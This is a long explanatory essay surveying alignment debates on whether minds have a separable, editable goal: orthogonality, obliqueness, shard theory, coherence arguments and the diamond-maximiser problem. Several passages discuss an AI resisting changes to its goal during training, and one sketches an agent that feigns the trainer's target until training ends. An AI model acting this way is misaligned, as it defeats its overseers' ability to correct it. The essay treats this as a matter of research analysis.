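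Some human values may be like this. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, suggested that many of them amount to "do what others do", "do what my moral authority tells me" or "do what a better version of me would do". Someone who wants to live as their community thinks right will act differently after moving to a new town or learning that they had misunderstood their neighbours, even though that underlying value hasn't changed. Charlie Steiner made the general point that you can program a goal to move. The result is equivalent to some fixed goal, but it still moves, just as the universe does even though it is equivalent to its field equations.

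The reply works for the parent but less well for the child who loved spaceships, because an instruction that covered the child's case would have to be something like "want whatever you come to want". That instruction would fit any life, so a specifier couldn't use it to choose an outcome.

Even where the reply works, it matters which source the agent learns from. Suppose the three-action agent wants to reach whatever place people call "the pond". It can reach it with probability 0.8 by taking action 1. If it could persuade everyone to call the car park "the pond", it could take action 3 and succeed with probability 0.9, so it has a reason to try. Its designers could prevent this by tying the goal to what people meant by "pond" on the day the agent was built, but then nobody's later thoughts about ponds would count. It might be better to tie the goal to what those people would have meant if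 they had thought about it for longer, but that requires some account of how their thinking would have gone.

So on this reply, the terms of a goal still need revising, and most of the goal's content comes from whatever the agent learns from, not from the stored instruction. The instruction may be short and permanent, but to know what it will lead to, whoever specifies the goal has to understand how the agent learns, and perhaps the people teaching it.

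### Human values as a goal still to be worked out

Vladimir Nesov defended the usual picture differently. He wrote that, on this picture, the complications nostalgebraist describes belong to one very detailed fixed goal. To find this goal, you would have to *extrapolate* human values, which roughly means working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected for as long as they needed. Human values would then differ from the paperclip maximiser's in detail but not in kind. On this view, spaceships, engineering and spin glasses could be one person's successive estimates of what they wanted all along.

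But the reflection may have no single endpoint. If the child had met an inspiring biology teacher at eighteen, they might have come to love beetles, and been just as happy with that after any amount of thought. There would then be several extrapolated goals and no fact about which one the eight-year-old had.

Even if there is just one, by the reply's own account nobody has it yet, and a person contains it only in the thinking that would eventually work it out. A specifier who looked inside the eight-year-old's mind would find no complicated goal to edit. Later in the same thread, Nesov himself agreed that people's actual values don't have the character of a wrapper-mind's goal. He thinks people, or AIs sufficiently like them, would do well to eventually build wrapper-minds to manage the universe on their behalf.

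A commenter called interstice distinguished how such a system acts from how it works inside. A mature civilisation might act as if it had a single goal while its members were bargaining with one another. Similarly, physicists can describe a falling stone as obeying Newton's laws from moment to moment, or as following the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, and get the same path. But the single-goal and bargaining descriptions suggest building different systems. Interstice argued that a small mistake in one utility function could ruin everything, while a civilisation of roughly human minds that started out slightly wrong might still reach something valuable through bargaining.

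A mind doesn't resemble a human one just because its goal can change. Donald Hobson gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and makes staples from then on. Its goal isn't fixed, so it isn't a wrapper-mind, but you still couldn't reason with it. Arguments and experience change people's aims in ways they can accept, which is what nostalgebraist values in people, but most ways a goal could change are nothing like that.

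### Values that are active only in some contexts

Alex Turner interpreted the story of the parent and the Napoleon machine differently. In his view, the parent's love had only ever been active in certain states of mind, such as when the parent thought of their child as having the features of the child they came to love, like being a living human. After learning about the machine, the parent began to describe that love more accurately, but he wouldn't say that their values had changed.

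Turner developed this idea with Quintin Pope under the name *shard theory*. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. After many such events, the person has an influence on their decisions that is active mainly around friends. This influence is a shard, which the summary defines as a computation in a biological or artificial neural network that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour.

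Unlike a shard, a utility function gives every possible outcome a number, including those the agent has never thought of. Turner stresses that the parent has not gone through all possible beings and judged whether each one really counts as their child.

Suppose the three-action agent wants the pond when it hears frogs and the orchard when it smells fruit, and each morning brings one or the other with equal probability. It gets where it wants to go 80% of the time on frog days and 70% on fruit days, or 75% overall. A single utility function that assigns 1 to reaching the place that matches the day's cue could also describe this behaviour, so on an ordinary morning nobody could tell this agent from one that had that fixed utility function.

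The two agents would respond differently if someone offered them, the evening before, a device that blocks the smell of fruit and brings frogs every morning. The agent with the single utility function would accept, because its success rate would rise to 80%. The agent with two shards, hearing no frogs and smelling no fruit that evening, would have no basis for deciding. If it did hear frogs that evening, and its wish for the pond extended to the next day, it would want the device, because its chance of reaching the pond would rise from 50% to 80%. If it smelled fruit, it would want a device that got rid of the frogs.

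### Values in how a mind comes up with plans

Pope also thinks that values affect which plans come to mind. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, he distinguished two ways in which people have values. They prefer some plans to others once they have thought of them, which is what a utility function represents. They also tend to think of acceptable plans first. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade. They are unlikely to think of blowing up the building so that her body flies out, so they don't have to reject the idea.

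The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people also think first of what is familiar or easy, which has little to do with their values. Pope answered that the difference depends partly on what other people approve of and partly on what the person would want to keep. Someone who programs better in Python than in JavaScript wouldn't mind a pill that reversed this by improving their JavaScript, but they would mind one that stopped them from being a good person. This distinction is reasonable, but it relies on the person's judgement about their own thinking, so it doesn't identify a part of the mind that holds the values.

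An earlier example of a failed search was a planner that considered only actions 1 and 2. By Pope's account, such a planner could instead be expressing a value. If the agent's history had left it with a strong tendency not to think of action 3, it would rarely visit the car park, whatever was in its table. Something outside the table would then partly determine the agent's effects.

In the discussion of wrapper-minds, someone proposed building one with a simple loop that keeps asking an oracle which command would lead to the most paperclips, then carries out the answer. Pope agreed that this would work with an oracle that could already find plans for any goal, but he doubted that one could so easily separate the search for good plans from the values that guide it. If you train a system to pursue many goals competently, he expects the result to be a system that *has* many goals, and you can't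 then simply swap them all for the one you wanted.

### A capable machine with local goals

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, is about whether a very capable machine could have goals that apply in some contexts and not others. Gillen thinks high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same in every context, and that a machine would abandon goals that vary with context if it reflected on them. The agent that wants to block the frogs on some evenings and the fruit on others suggests why. Matt, his partner in the dialogue, thinks high capability requires only being good at pursuing goals, and that the context may determine which goals, if any, the machine pursues.

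Their example is a machine that can complete a six-month research project in machine learning, which requires it to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. Matt thinks it might know how to break into a server to get more computing power and never consider doing so. This would be because its habit of planning didn't extend that far, not because it was following a rule against hacking. Similarly, a system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard. Matt therefore separates how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses for planning.

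Gillen replied that research consists largely of noticing what you lack and finding a way to get it. A machine that can do new research must have practised this in thousands of different situations. He claimed that in any really novel project he could find more than ten steps that are less like the machine's training than getting extra computing power is. It would be odd if such a general habit stopped working just when what the machine lacked was computing power.

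Matt then described some ways in which training might shape a machine's behaviour without changing its goal. If its developers trained it never to use the letter "g" in its written reasoning, it probably wouldn't compare strategies by how many g's they contain, but it might become a little less likely to try a technique called "graph aggregation". If they trained it to favour a particular scientist's research style, it might overlook some effective strategies that other researchers would have found, even though its goal gave it no reason to.

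Gillen accepted that training can do this, but doubted that the effects would last. After six months, a machine with a research style might notice that it rarely has ideas of a certain kind and try to have more, perhaps by asking others how they come up with theirs. If the style were part of its goal, the machine would keep the style even after learning that it slowed the research. So a rough test of whether a tendency is part of an agent's goal is whether the agent keeps it after learning that it hinders the agent's other aims. Some human habits seem to pass this test and others seem to fail it. People often work around a bias once they know about it, but many would rather earn less than stop being honest.

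Matt and Gillen did not agree, and they stopped before properly discussing reflection. If Matt is right, a specifier who edits a capable machine's goal may leave much of its behaviour unexplained. On Gillen's view, the goal is a better guide to what the machine will eventually do, but getting the goal right matters more.

### Orthogonality

The slot picture draws support from the *orthogonality thesis*, Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Someone who accepts the thesis may imagine a mind as an amount of intelligence plus a goal, either of which can be changed without changing the other.

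The orthogonality thesis does not rule out intelligent minds with no separate goal. Stuart Armstrong's paper defending it, *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, says in a footnote that we have to assume the agent has goals, and that it is very hard to determine whether something is a goal-based agent. The thesis also does not imply that a given goal is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes advocates for moving from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is probable.

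Bostrom argued that it would be enough for an agent to have certain standing desires strong enough to override everything else. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects that developers can't directly program values into an AI. That is a fair point about how to produce such an agent, but Bostrom only needed the agent to be possible.

### Obliqueness

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, separates several claims about how goals relate to intelligence. The two forms of orthogonality are Eliezer Yudkowsky's.

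| Claim | What it says |
|---|---|
| Weak orthogonality | Arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. |
| Strong orthogonality | Apart from how hard the goal itself is to compute, there is no extra difficulty in an intelligent agent's having it. |
| Diagonality | As intelligence increases, final goals converge to a single point. |
| Obliqueness | Strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false. Agents tend not to divide into values that are independent of intelligence and beliefs that converge as it increases. |

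Strong orthogonality seems to imply that an agent's program is about as long as the combined length of its goal and the part that makes it intelligent. If a planner takes 10,000 lines of code and a goal takes 500, the agent should need about 10,500. But suppose the goal is to make symmetrical patterns, and the planner already contains 400 of the lines the goal needs because it has to recognise such patterns. The agent then needs only about 10,100. That goal suits the planner better than others of the same length, and Taylor expects such overlaps to be common. She adds in the comments that an animal without a certain complexity of brain is unlikely to be social, and so to have the values of social animals, and that an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs.

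Another of her arguments concerns the exchange between beliefs and values from the discussion of heavy and light water. Suppose an agent must choose between the pond and the orchard. The pond is worth 1 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, and the orchard is worth 0.5 either way. If the agent gives a wet year a probability of 0.4, the pond has an expected utility of 0.4 and the orchard 0.5, so the agent goes to the orchard.

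A second agent thinks the odds of a wet year are twice as high, which makes the probability 0.57, but it cares half as much about anything that happens in a wet year. For this agent the pond is worth 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.29 and the orchard is worth 0.57 × 0.25 + 0.43 × 0.5 = 0.36. These are the first agent's figures divided by 1.4, so the second agent also goes to the orchard. If both agents agree on how likely each weather report is in each kind of year, they will still make the same choice after any report, because each report changes both agents' odds by the same factor.

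Taylor argues that we can redescribe values as beliefs in this way, and nobody thinks beliefs are independent of intelligence, so we should doubt that values are. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's result, it concerns only what we can infer from behaviour. The two agents' tables still contain different numbers.

Her argument from *logical induction* is about how an agent thinks when it doesn't have time to work everything out. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor disprove them. The probabilities of these statements neither converge on one right answer nor stay where they started. They might seem like values, which no amount of thinking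 determines, because the algorithm could settle on any probability for an undecidable statement. But the algorithm can't generally tell in advance which statements are undecidable, and as it runs it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit its other beliefs.

If an agent stored its value judgements in such a system, they would also change as it thought. The classical agent avoids this by keeping its utilities out of the calculation of what is true, which is easy when there are only three places to consider. An agent that couldn't list every outcome beforehand would have to work out many of its utilities as it went along, and would be more like Taylor's example.

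In his best-known argument for orthogonality, Yudkowsky asks you to imagine that aliens will pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip you make. You could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do the same. Taylor largely accepts this, but notes that the thought experiment gives you a strange belief in place of a strange desire. A cleverer person would also form different beliefs about what the aliens were likely to pay for, and would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

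A commenter replied that weak orthogonality still holds, since for any coherent utility function stated in realistic terms, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that utility function. This is compatible with Taylor's thesis, which is about how minds tend to turn out, and she herself rejects diagonality partly because a paperclip maximiser seems possible. The tendency matters more to a specifier, because an agent that could exist in principle is little help if the available ways of making minds produce ones whose values change as they get smarter.

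Nobody knows how much they would move. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or nearly diagonal, though she says she isn't sure what question this answers. The commenter thought 60 degrees more likely, which is also a guess.

### The drive without an object

Taylor took the name "obliqueness" from Benson-Tilsen, who has revised his own scheme in a similar direction. He originally suspected that nearly all minds have a supporting structure, even if they have no goal element. His example is someone who has a drive to protect their children but has no children. The drive already exists in some sense, and when a child arrives, it becomes the goal of protecting that child. So the childless person seemed to have the supporting structure without the goal element.

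Benson-Tilsen later added a note calling this a strange way to put it. The drive includes rules about what it will attach to and how, and these rules are a kind of preference about which preferences to form. Another of his examples is a preference for having coherent preferences. Such preferences help specify what the mind ends up doing, so they belong to both the goal element and the supporting structure, which he now says are not well separated.

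We can give the three-action agent a drive without an object by filling its utility table with zeros and adding a rule that assigns 1 to the first place it reaches. Its actions all tie at the start, so it takes action 1, and with probability 0.8 it will want the pond from then on. If it broke ties by taking action 2 instead, it would come to want the orchard with probability 0.7. The tie-breaking rule was a minor detail of the original agent's planner, but here it has more influence over where the agent spends its life than anything in the blank table.

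The rule about the first place is small, and changing it can redirect the agent, so by Benson-Tilsen's criteria it is a good candidate for a goal element. But it also fills the table and so puts a goal in force, which the supporting structure was supposed to do. Once the table is full, the agent no longer consults the rule, and a specifier who wanted to redirect the agent would have to edit the table. This makes it hard to call the rule the goal and the table merely its consequence.

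Benson-Tilsen conceded that the concepts "don't really work" when replying to a commenter who had raised values such as democracy, freedom and justice. Suppose the members of a village want an orchard, and also want to decide such things by vote. Persuading them to want a pond instead could leave everything else about the village as it was, but replacing their wish to vote with a wish to obey a king would also change how they make decisions.

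## Whether growing minds come to have a separable goal

A mind that has no separable goal today might still acquire one. Whether it does depends on its goal-making process, which Benson-Tilsen calls the "telotect". This process produces the goal element and its supporting structure.

### Where goals come from

Many processes can do this. Evolution built the circuits that make people hungry and fond of their children. Training adjusts a neural network's connections until the network tends to bring about certain results. Someone may think for a year and decide to become a doctor. An agent can also adopt a new rule, as the causal decision theorist did when it rewrote itself before Newcomb's problem.

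Once the process has finished, its history adds nothing to a prediction of what the mind will do. Suppose one programmer typed 1, 0, 0 into the three-action agent's utility table, and another chose where to put the 1 by rolling a die and happened to get the same table. Both agents take action 1. In symbols,

P(action | table, model, planner, history) = P(action | table, model, planner).

The history still matters to someone who wants to make more agents like these, because another roll of the die would give a different table two times out of three. The history also matters if the goal refers to it. For example, an agent that wants whatever its maker meant by "pond" has to find out who its maker was.

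The current table is also a poor guide to the long run if the process is still changing it. If a teacher rewrites the table every evening, tonight's version predicts what the agent will do tomorrow but not next year.

Several processes shape people's goals, and they work at different speeds. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps, then die and lose what they learned. Evolution then slightly changes the balance of traits in the next generation. He therefore considers human evolution a bad analogy for how training gives AI systems their abilities. This difference in speed also matters for goals. Evolution shaped how people learn to want things, but a person's love of spaceships or spin glasses came from experiences during that person's life.

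### Minds that grow under their own power

Benson-Tilsen asks in particular about minds that can grow "mostly under [their] own power" from a core that people could feasibly build. Such a mind finds new ideas on its own, so identifying its manufacturer doesn't explain what it will do. Similarly, a gardener who plants a seed from a sweet apple doesn't know how the new tree's fruit will taste, because apple seedlings often differ a lot from their parents.

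He first wrote that if a mind is entirely autonomous, the question of what specifies its effects has no answer. He later corrected this to say that the mind can specify its own effects, and may have to, because it starts out incoherent and keeps revising its concepts. Each time it revises them, it has to choose how to care about things in its new terms, as the three-action agent did when its pond turned out to be a pool and a hollow. A specifier who wants to choose such a mind's ultimate effects has to know in advance how it will make these choices.

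He is also interested in natural minds, which are easy to design or likely to exist, and don't depend on a delicate balance. The classical agent proves that a mind with a separate goal is possible, but leaves open whether growing minds tend to become like it.

### Soares's position

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has long said that most of the difficulty lies in pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and much less of it in deciding what to point it at. Some readers thought he meant that any practical AI would have a goal slot, and that the hard part was putting the right goal into it. He wrote a clarification to say that he believes something quite different:

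- By default, the first minds that humanity makes will be a mess of interconnected makeshift parts, with no clearly separate goal. What they eventually do will depend on the details of how they reflect and resolve their internal tensions.
- Giving such a mind even something close to a goal slot, one that stays stable while the mind operates and reflects, requires a mastery of cognition. People are very unlikely to achieve this if they just try to build a mind, without favouring designs that are easier to understand and aim.
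- By the time an AI has fully become a superintelligence, it will have sorted out much of the mess and will pursue a particular goal, at least as far as its behaviour shows. Soares also guesses that its parts will be cleanly separated.
- This won't help the specifier, because by then the AI won't let anyone touch its goal.

He adds that the superintelligence's goal probably won't be a single point of failure. The three-action agent could avoid one by storing three copies of its utility table and following the majority. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that at least two were corrupt would be about 0.03%. The goal would still be separate from the rest of the agent, but a specifier who edited one copy would not change the agent's behavior.

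Soares also thinks that if a mind can find actions that force the future into a narrow range, we can often reasonably describe it as pursuing an objective, even while it is still a mess. Such a description could be accurate and still wouldn't give someone trying to specify the mind's goal a part to edit.

He does not argue for any of these claims in his clarification. A commenter doubted the third because humans, the only general intelligences we know, seem to stay uncertain about their goals. The case for convergence has to rest on arguments about what happens to minds with unstable or conflicting goals.

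### Rival selves

Rob Bensinger, who also worked at the institute, compared an agent whose goals change over time to a group of agents fighting over resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf has very different goals. Once human-Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, brainwash it or cure herself. The two might instead agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise. Both would tend to prefer this to a struggle in which Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off.

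On this argument, an agent doesn't need a stable goal to start making its goals stable, because each of its temporary selves would like one goal to last, even though they disagree about which.

Suppose an agent wants as many ponds as possible on odd days and as many orchards as possible on even days. It starts with ten plots of each, and in a day it can either convert four plots from one to the other or clear three new ones. If it always does what gets it the most plots of the kind it wants that day, it turns four orchards into ponds one day and four ponds back into orchards the next. After a hundred days, it still has ten of each. If its odd-day and even-day selves had agreed to clear new land instead, it would have 160 of each.

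Instead of agreeing on a single goal, the two selves could keep their own goals and build locks to enforce a treaty between them. A specifier who examined this agent would find two goals and a treaty, and changing one of the goals might only lead the selves to renegotiate.

The argument also assumes that each self cares about days when it isn't in charge. If the odd-day self wanted only to dig ponds today, it would have no reason to bargain with the even-day self or to chain it up. Many human desires are similarly limited to the present. Someone hungry at noon doesn't usually resent that they won't be hungry at two. Bensinger's argument is therefore more convincing for goals about the lasting state of the world, which are the most relevant to ultimate effects.

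### What consistency requires

Another argument for convergence is that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent prefers the pond to the orchard, the orchard to the car park and the car park to the pond, and will pay a dollar for each move to a place it prefers. After three moves it is back where it started, with three dollars less. According to this *coherence argument*, an agent that avoids all such losses will have preferences that a utility function can represent.

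Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour. If utilities can apply to whole histories of the world, then any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to the history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all the others. By this standard, a robot that twitches forever is coherent. So is the agent that pays three dollars to travel in a circle, since it may enjoy the trip. Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar construction in their example of a person who always wants to do exactly what they are doing.

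Getting from coherence to a recognisable goal requires a further assumption about what the agent cares about or achieves. One commenter on nostalgebraist's first post suggested looking at the agent's effects. If a mind has large effects, its actions must have added up to produce them, so those actions must have pointed in the same direction to some extent.

Suppose an agent plants or uproots one tree a day for 10,000 days. If it tosses a coin each day to decide, the number of trees will change by about 80 on average, up or down. If it always plants, it will add 10,000 trees. If it plants on 60% of days and uproots on the rest, it will add about 2,000, still far more than the change expected from coin tosses. Large effects are evidence that a mind's actions have an overall direction, but many of those actions may still go against it.

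The same commenter suggested that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any goal will tend to want to change itself, but called this "very much not a theorem" and hoped it was false. A possible counterexample is a *satisficer*, which accepts any result that is good enough. If the three-action agent accepts any action that gives it at least a 15% chance of reaching the pond, it may take either action 1 or action 2 and has no obvious reason to turn itself into a maximiser.

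Another commenter suggested that a mind's parts might trade with one another as in a market, without converging on one utility function, and cited John Wentworth's discussion of such systems. A simple example is an agent with one part that wants ponds and another that wants orchards, where either part can veto a change that leaves it worse off. The changes this agent accepts can never bring it back to where it started, because each makes at least one part better off and neither worse off. So nobody can drain its money as they could with the first agent, but it has no fixed rate at which it would give up ponds for orchards.

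This agent misses opportunities. Suppose each day brings one of two equally likely offers: five ponds for one orchard, or five orchards for one pond. The agent refuses every offer because each would leave one part worse off. If the parts agreed in advance to accept every offer, each would gain an average of two plots a day. Parts that can make binding agreements therefore have some reason to settle on a common rate of exchange, which would make the agent act more as if it had a single utility function.

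### Training towards one target

Thane Ruthenis argued that the processes that give minds goals push them toward having a single fixed goal. Evolution and the usual methods of training neural networks are *greedy*: they make small local changes that improve an agent's performance by some standard, R. A calculator can do well by its standard without having any goal. But in a sufficiently complex and varied set of environments, Ruthenis argued, any fixed collection of habits will sometimes lead away from R, so an agent has to aim at R itself to do well everywhere. Some environments will also give the agent so few resources that pursuing any other goal hurts its performance, so training will tend to remove those goals. The agent would then approach a wrapper-mind, a mind in which one fixed goal governs everything else.

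Suppose training rewards the three-action agent for reaching the pond, and the agent learns to follow the sound of frogs. If each new environment has a 5% chance of having the frogs somewhere else, the habit has only a 0.6% chance of working in a hundred environments in a row, so more varied training would probably expose the habit.

Critics replied that an agent could also avoid further updates without pursuing R, by ceasing to explore, avoiding situations in which it would get a reward, or breaking out of training. An agent that wanted orchards and understood its training could go to the pond in all hundred environments and then go to orchards once the training was over. Varied tests can catch an agent that confuses frogs with ponds, but this one could pass them because it knows exactly what the trainer wants.

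There may also be no series of small improvements leading from the untrained agent to one that pursues R. The claim that hard enough training produces such an agent becomes a tautology if we explain every exception by saying the training wasn't hard enough.

Ruthenis then restated the argument. An agent with limited memory can't store a habit for every situation in a complex world, so it needs machinery for inventing new ones. Training would build this machinery to serve R and correct it when it served something else. A critic agreed that a capable agent would need such machinery, but not that it had to control the rest of the agent. The agent's existing habits could use it in unfamiliar situations, just as people use their ability to plan for whatever they want.

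The critic added that a mutation making all human planning serve reproduction might have spread, but evolution probably couldn't reach it by small steps. Ruthenis answered that an agent would spend some time in training after it could plan but before it could escape, just as humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers under natural selection. This would give training time to correct the agent's aims, but the comparison also weakens his case, because people still plan careers and use contraception after all those generations of selection.

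Ruthenis thinks training pushes agents toward becoming wrapper-minds but may stop halfway, as evolution did with humans, so he does not expect it to produce clean ones. He also expects capable agents to use explicit planning to decide on a project, such as making coffee, but to leave most of the movements to habit, because planning is slow.

### New values and new minds

Pope doubts that minds which learn have a single hidden goal from the start. He thinks they have a range of values that vary with the situation and change as the minds meet new situations. When a mind enters an area its values are poorly suited to, those values may give it a reason to adopt a new one.

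In Pope's example, someone with ordinary values such as "don't steal" and "be nice" has to choose a charity. They consider classical utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most happiness overall. It helps them compare charities, but it also has implications for stealing, which they already have a view on. They can look for cases where utilitarianism conflicts with their old values, and then modify it, restrict it to questions like charity, or reject it. Pope thinks much of moral philosophy is this kind of negotiation, and expects most learning systems with values to do something similar.

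Pope also thinks a mind's existing values negotiate with each other. Sufficiently rational parts of a mind should agree on a policy that no part could improve for itself without making another worse off, and the mind would then act as though it had a utility function. This is a form of convergence, but the function would describe a bargain that the mind might later have to reopen to admit another value. Pope is also less worried than many others about getting a mind's values slightly wrong, because if both humans and AIs have spreads of values, theirs could partly overlap with ours.

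Vladimir Nesov thinks the first capable AIs might, like humans, have no clear goals, and he calls such minds "proto-agents". They could still share practical purposes, such as mastering manufacturing and protecting themselves from more dangerous AIs. They might also want to reflect for a long time before deciding what to do with the universe, and then build minds with fixed goals to carry out that decision. The first minds would then produce the goals of later minds without ever acquiring a separable goal of their own.

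Nesov hopes that minds which begin without definite goals might reach similar conclusions, so that somewhat alien AIs would, on reflection, give weight to what humans want. He calls this a "technical miracle". It would require the minds' starting interests to make little difference in the end. But the example of the child who might have come to love either spin glasses or beetles suggests that the outcome can vary a lot even without a fixed starting goal.

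### The diamond maximiser

These disagreements bear on a problem posed by researchers at Soares's institute, which is how to build an AI that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond is much easier to define than human values, since it is roughly a material in which each carbon atom bonds to four others. The designer may even assume unrealistic amounts of computing power. The system must definitely pursue this one simple thing, because anyone who could build it would have learned something about how to point a mind at a target in general. Soares describes the problem as one way to draw attention to the challenge of organising a mind around something like a goal slot.

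Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, described how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He was testing whether the AI would end up with the intended interest, so in his story it doesn't matter if the AI kills everyone on the way. He invented many of the details and expected some of them to be wrong. The main steps are:

1. The AI learns about the world from a large body of data and by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. This gives it a concept of diamonds.
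2. Its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds, but not for approaching sapphires, chairs or other shiny white objects. Since it already has the right concept, the easiest thing for it to learn is something like "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".
3. The trainers put diamonds at the end of harder and harder tasks, including mazes and chess games. They also offer it two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average.
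4. The AI comes to understand how training changes it. It predicts that it will get fewer diamonds if it stops caring about them, so it begins to prevent such changes.
5. Its various values agree to merge into one utility function.

By the last step, the AI also cares somewhat about power, reward, games and human approval. Its interest in diamonds is made up of several shards, influences on its decisions that are active in different situations. One leads it to acquire diamonds and another leads it to look at them. If the second took over whenever a diamond was nearby, the AI might stop to look at it and miss a brief chance to get a hundred more elsewhere. Getting the hundred first and looking at the nearby one later would serve both shards better. The AI therefore rewrites itself to remove such conflicts, and ends up with a stable utility function that applies in every situation.

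Although Turner has criticised the usual picture of minds with fixed goals, his story also ends with a mind that has a fixed goal. He and Soares disagree mainly about what that goal would be and whether the trainers could influence it.

Soares replied that training an AI only to approach diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. If the trainers added tasks that required it to think, the rewards for those tasks would also encourage other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The AI might turn out to care about glittering things rather than diamonds, or about being near diamonds but not about how many there were.

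He also thought Turner had said almost nothing about why the interest in diamonds would win when the AI reflected. Many people could drop a nuclear bomb but couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one. If they noticed the inconsistency, they might decide to care more about distant people or less about nearby ones. People don't always side with their strongest feeling either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but decide on reflection that the unease was right.

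Turner answered that mazes and chess games do require thought, and that the AI could have interests besides diamonds. If it mainly chose plans by how many diamonds they led to, it would reject a plan to adopt a utility function that led to none. He agreed that strong values can eliminate a weaker one that conflicts with them, but he expected the AI to compromise among many of its values instead. For instance, it might use one kind of comet to make diamonds and another to make staples.

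The terms of the final agreement could matter a lot. Suppose one part of the three-action agent wants the pond and another wants the orchard, and they merge into a utility function that gives the pond utility w and the orchard 1 − w. Action 1 is then worth 0.1 + 0.7w and action 2 is worth 0.7 − 0.5w, so the agent takes action 1 if w is above one half and action 2 if it is below. Turner's best guess is that each part's influence in such an agreement is roughly proportional to its strength, provided the mind endorses that part on reflection. But a part with 49% of the influence would have no effect on which of these two actions the agent took. That part would do better if the agent had many resources to divide and each extra pond mattered less than the one before.

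A commenter suggested that the parts of the AI most closely tied to planning, such as a wish for knowledge or power, would have an advantage because they would do the reflecting. The AI might plan around its other interests, as people plan around an urge to eat ice cream whenever they see it. Someone else proposed rewarding the AI during training when its reflections led it to want more diamonds. This could help, but only if its later reflections resembled the rewarded ones.

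Wentworth objected to an earlier step because the trainers will sometimes reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake. If 20 of 1,000 rewarded stones are fakes, the concept "looks like a diamond to people" fits all 1,000 rewards and the concept "diamond" fits only 980. The AI may then come to care more about whether a stone looks like a diamond than whether it is one, and choose by appearance when the two conflict. Turner replied that the AI could care about both, and that many other rewards would strengthen its interest in real diamonds. This answer is reasonable if the AI only has to make a lot of diamonds, but it would not be enough for a diamond maximiser.

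Turner said he wasn't trying to build a maximiser. He thinks getting a mind to settle on maximising a single simple quantity would be extremely hard and unnatural, and that the institute should not have chosen this problem. Soares thinks that even if Turner's method produced some diamonds, it would teach us little about how to aim a mind reliably. Turner compared it to computer vision, where researchers can train excellent systems without being able to write the internal features by hand.

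If his plan worked, a specifier could influence a mind's ultimate effects through its training. But they might not be able to find the resulting goal in the finished mind, and they would have to trust the AI's own account of its values or check them some other way.

### Whether competition favours some goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post by lumpenspace, argues that growing minds will converge on pursuing intelligence itself. The post accepts that a highly intelligent mind need not share human morality, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But it argues that we shouldn't expect a mind that keeps improving itself to stay bound to a simple goal that happened to emerge during training.

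Such a mind would have to work out what "paperclip" meant every time its concepts changed. It would also have to resist changes that made it more adaptable and defend itself against rivals without these burdens. The post draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that minds under selection come to want things like self-preservation and resources for their own sake. lumpenspace gives humans as an example of goals growing with intelligence, since their primate desires for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

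How much such a burden matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose one group of agents increases its resources by 10% a year, and another grows by 9.9% because it spends some effort on preserving a simple goal. If they start equal, the first group takes about 760 years to have twice as much as the second. If the second starts with a million times as much, the first needs about 15,000 years to catch up. A group with such a lead might eliminate its rivals long before then.

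The post accepts that this could happen and calls it the real crux, but argues that even an agent with no rivals would need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. That is true, but the agent could value intelligence only as a means. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to think hard about these problems for the sake of its paperclips.

Some critics thought the post misunderstood orthogonality. They argued that even the strong form is about how hard it would be for someone with a deep understanding of intelligence to design a mind with a given goal, and that it has never implied every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. If they are right, much of the dispute is about what "orthogonality" means, and both sides can agree that some goals are more likely than others.

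They disagree more about what reflection does. The post expresses doubt that a mind could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. A critic answered that it would notice and not care. Knowing where a goal came from doesn't necessarily give someone a reason to drop it. People know that evolution gave them many of their values, and they usually keep them anyway.

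Another critic doubted that intelligence always wins. Ants are very successful because they suit their environments, and small, simple agents that copied themselves quickly might outcompete much cleverer ones. A commenter noted that even if minds did converge on seeking more intelligence, they could do so in endless ways, such as by learning different kinds of mathematics. A specifier who knew only that a mind would seek intelligence would still not know what it would do with the world.

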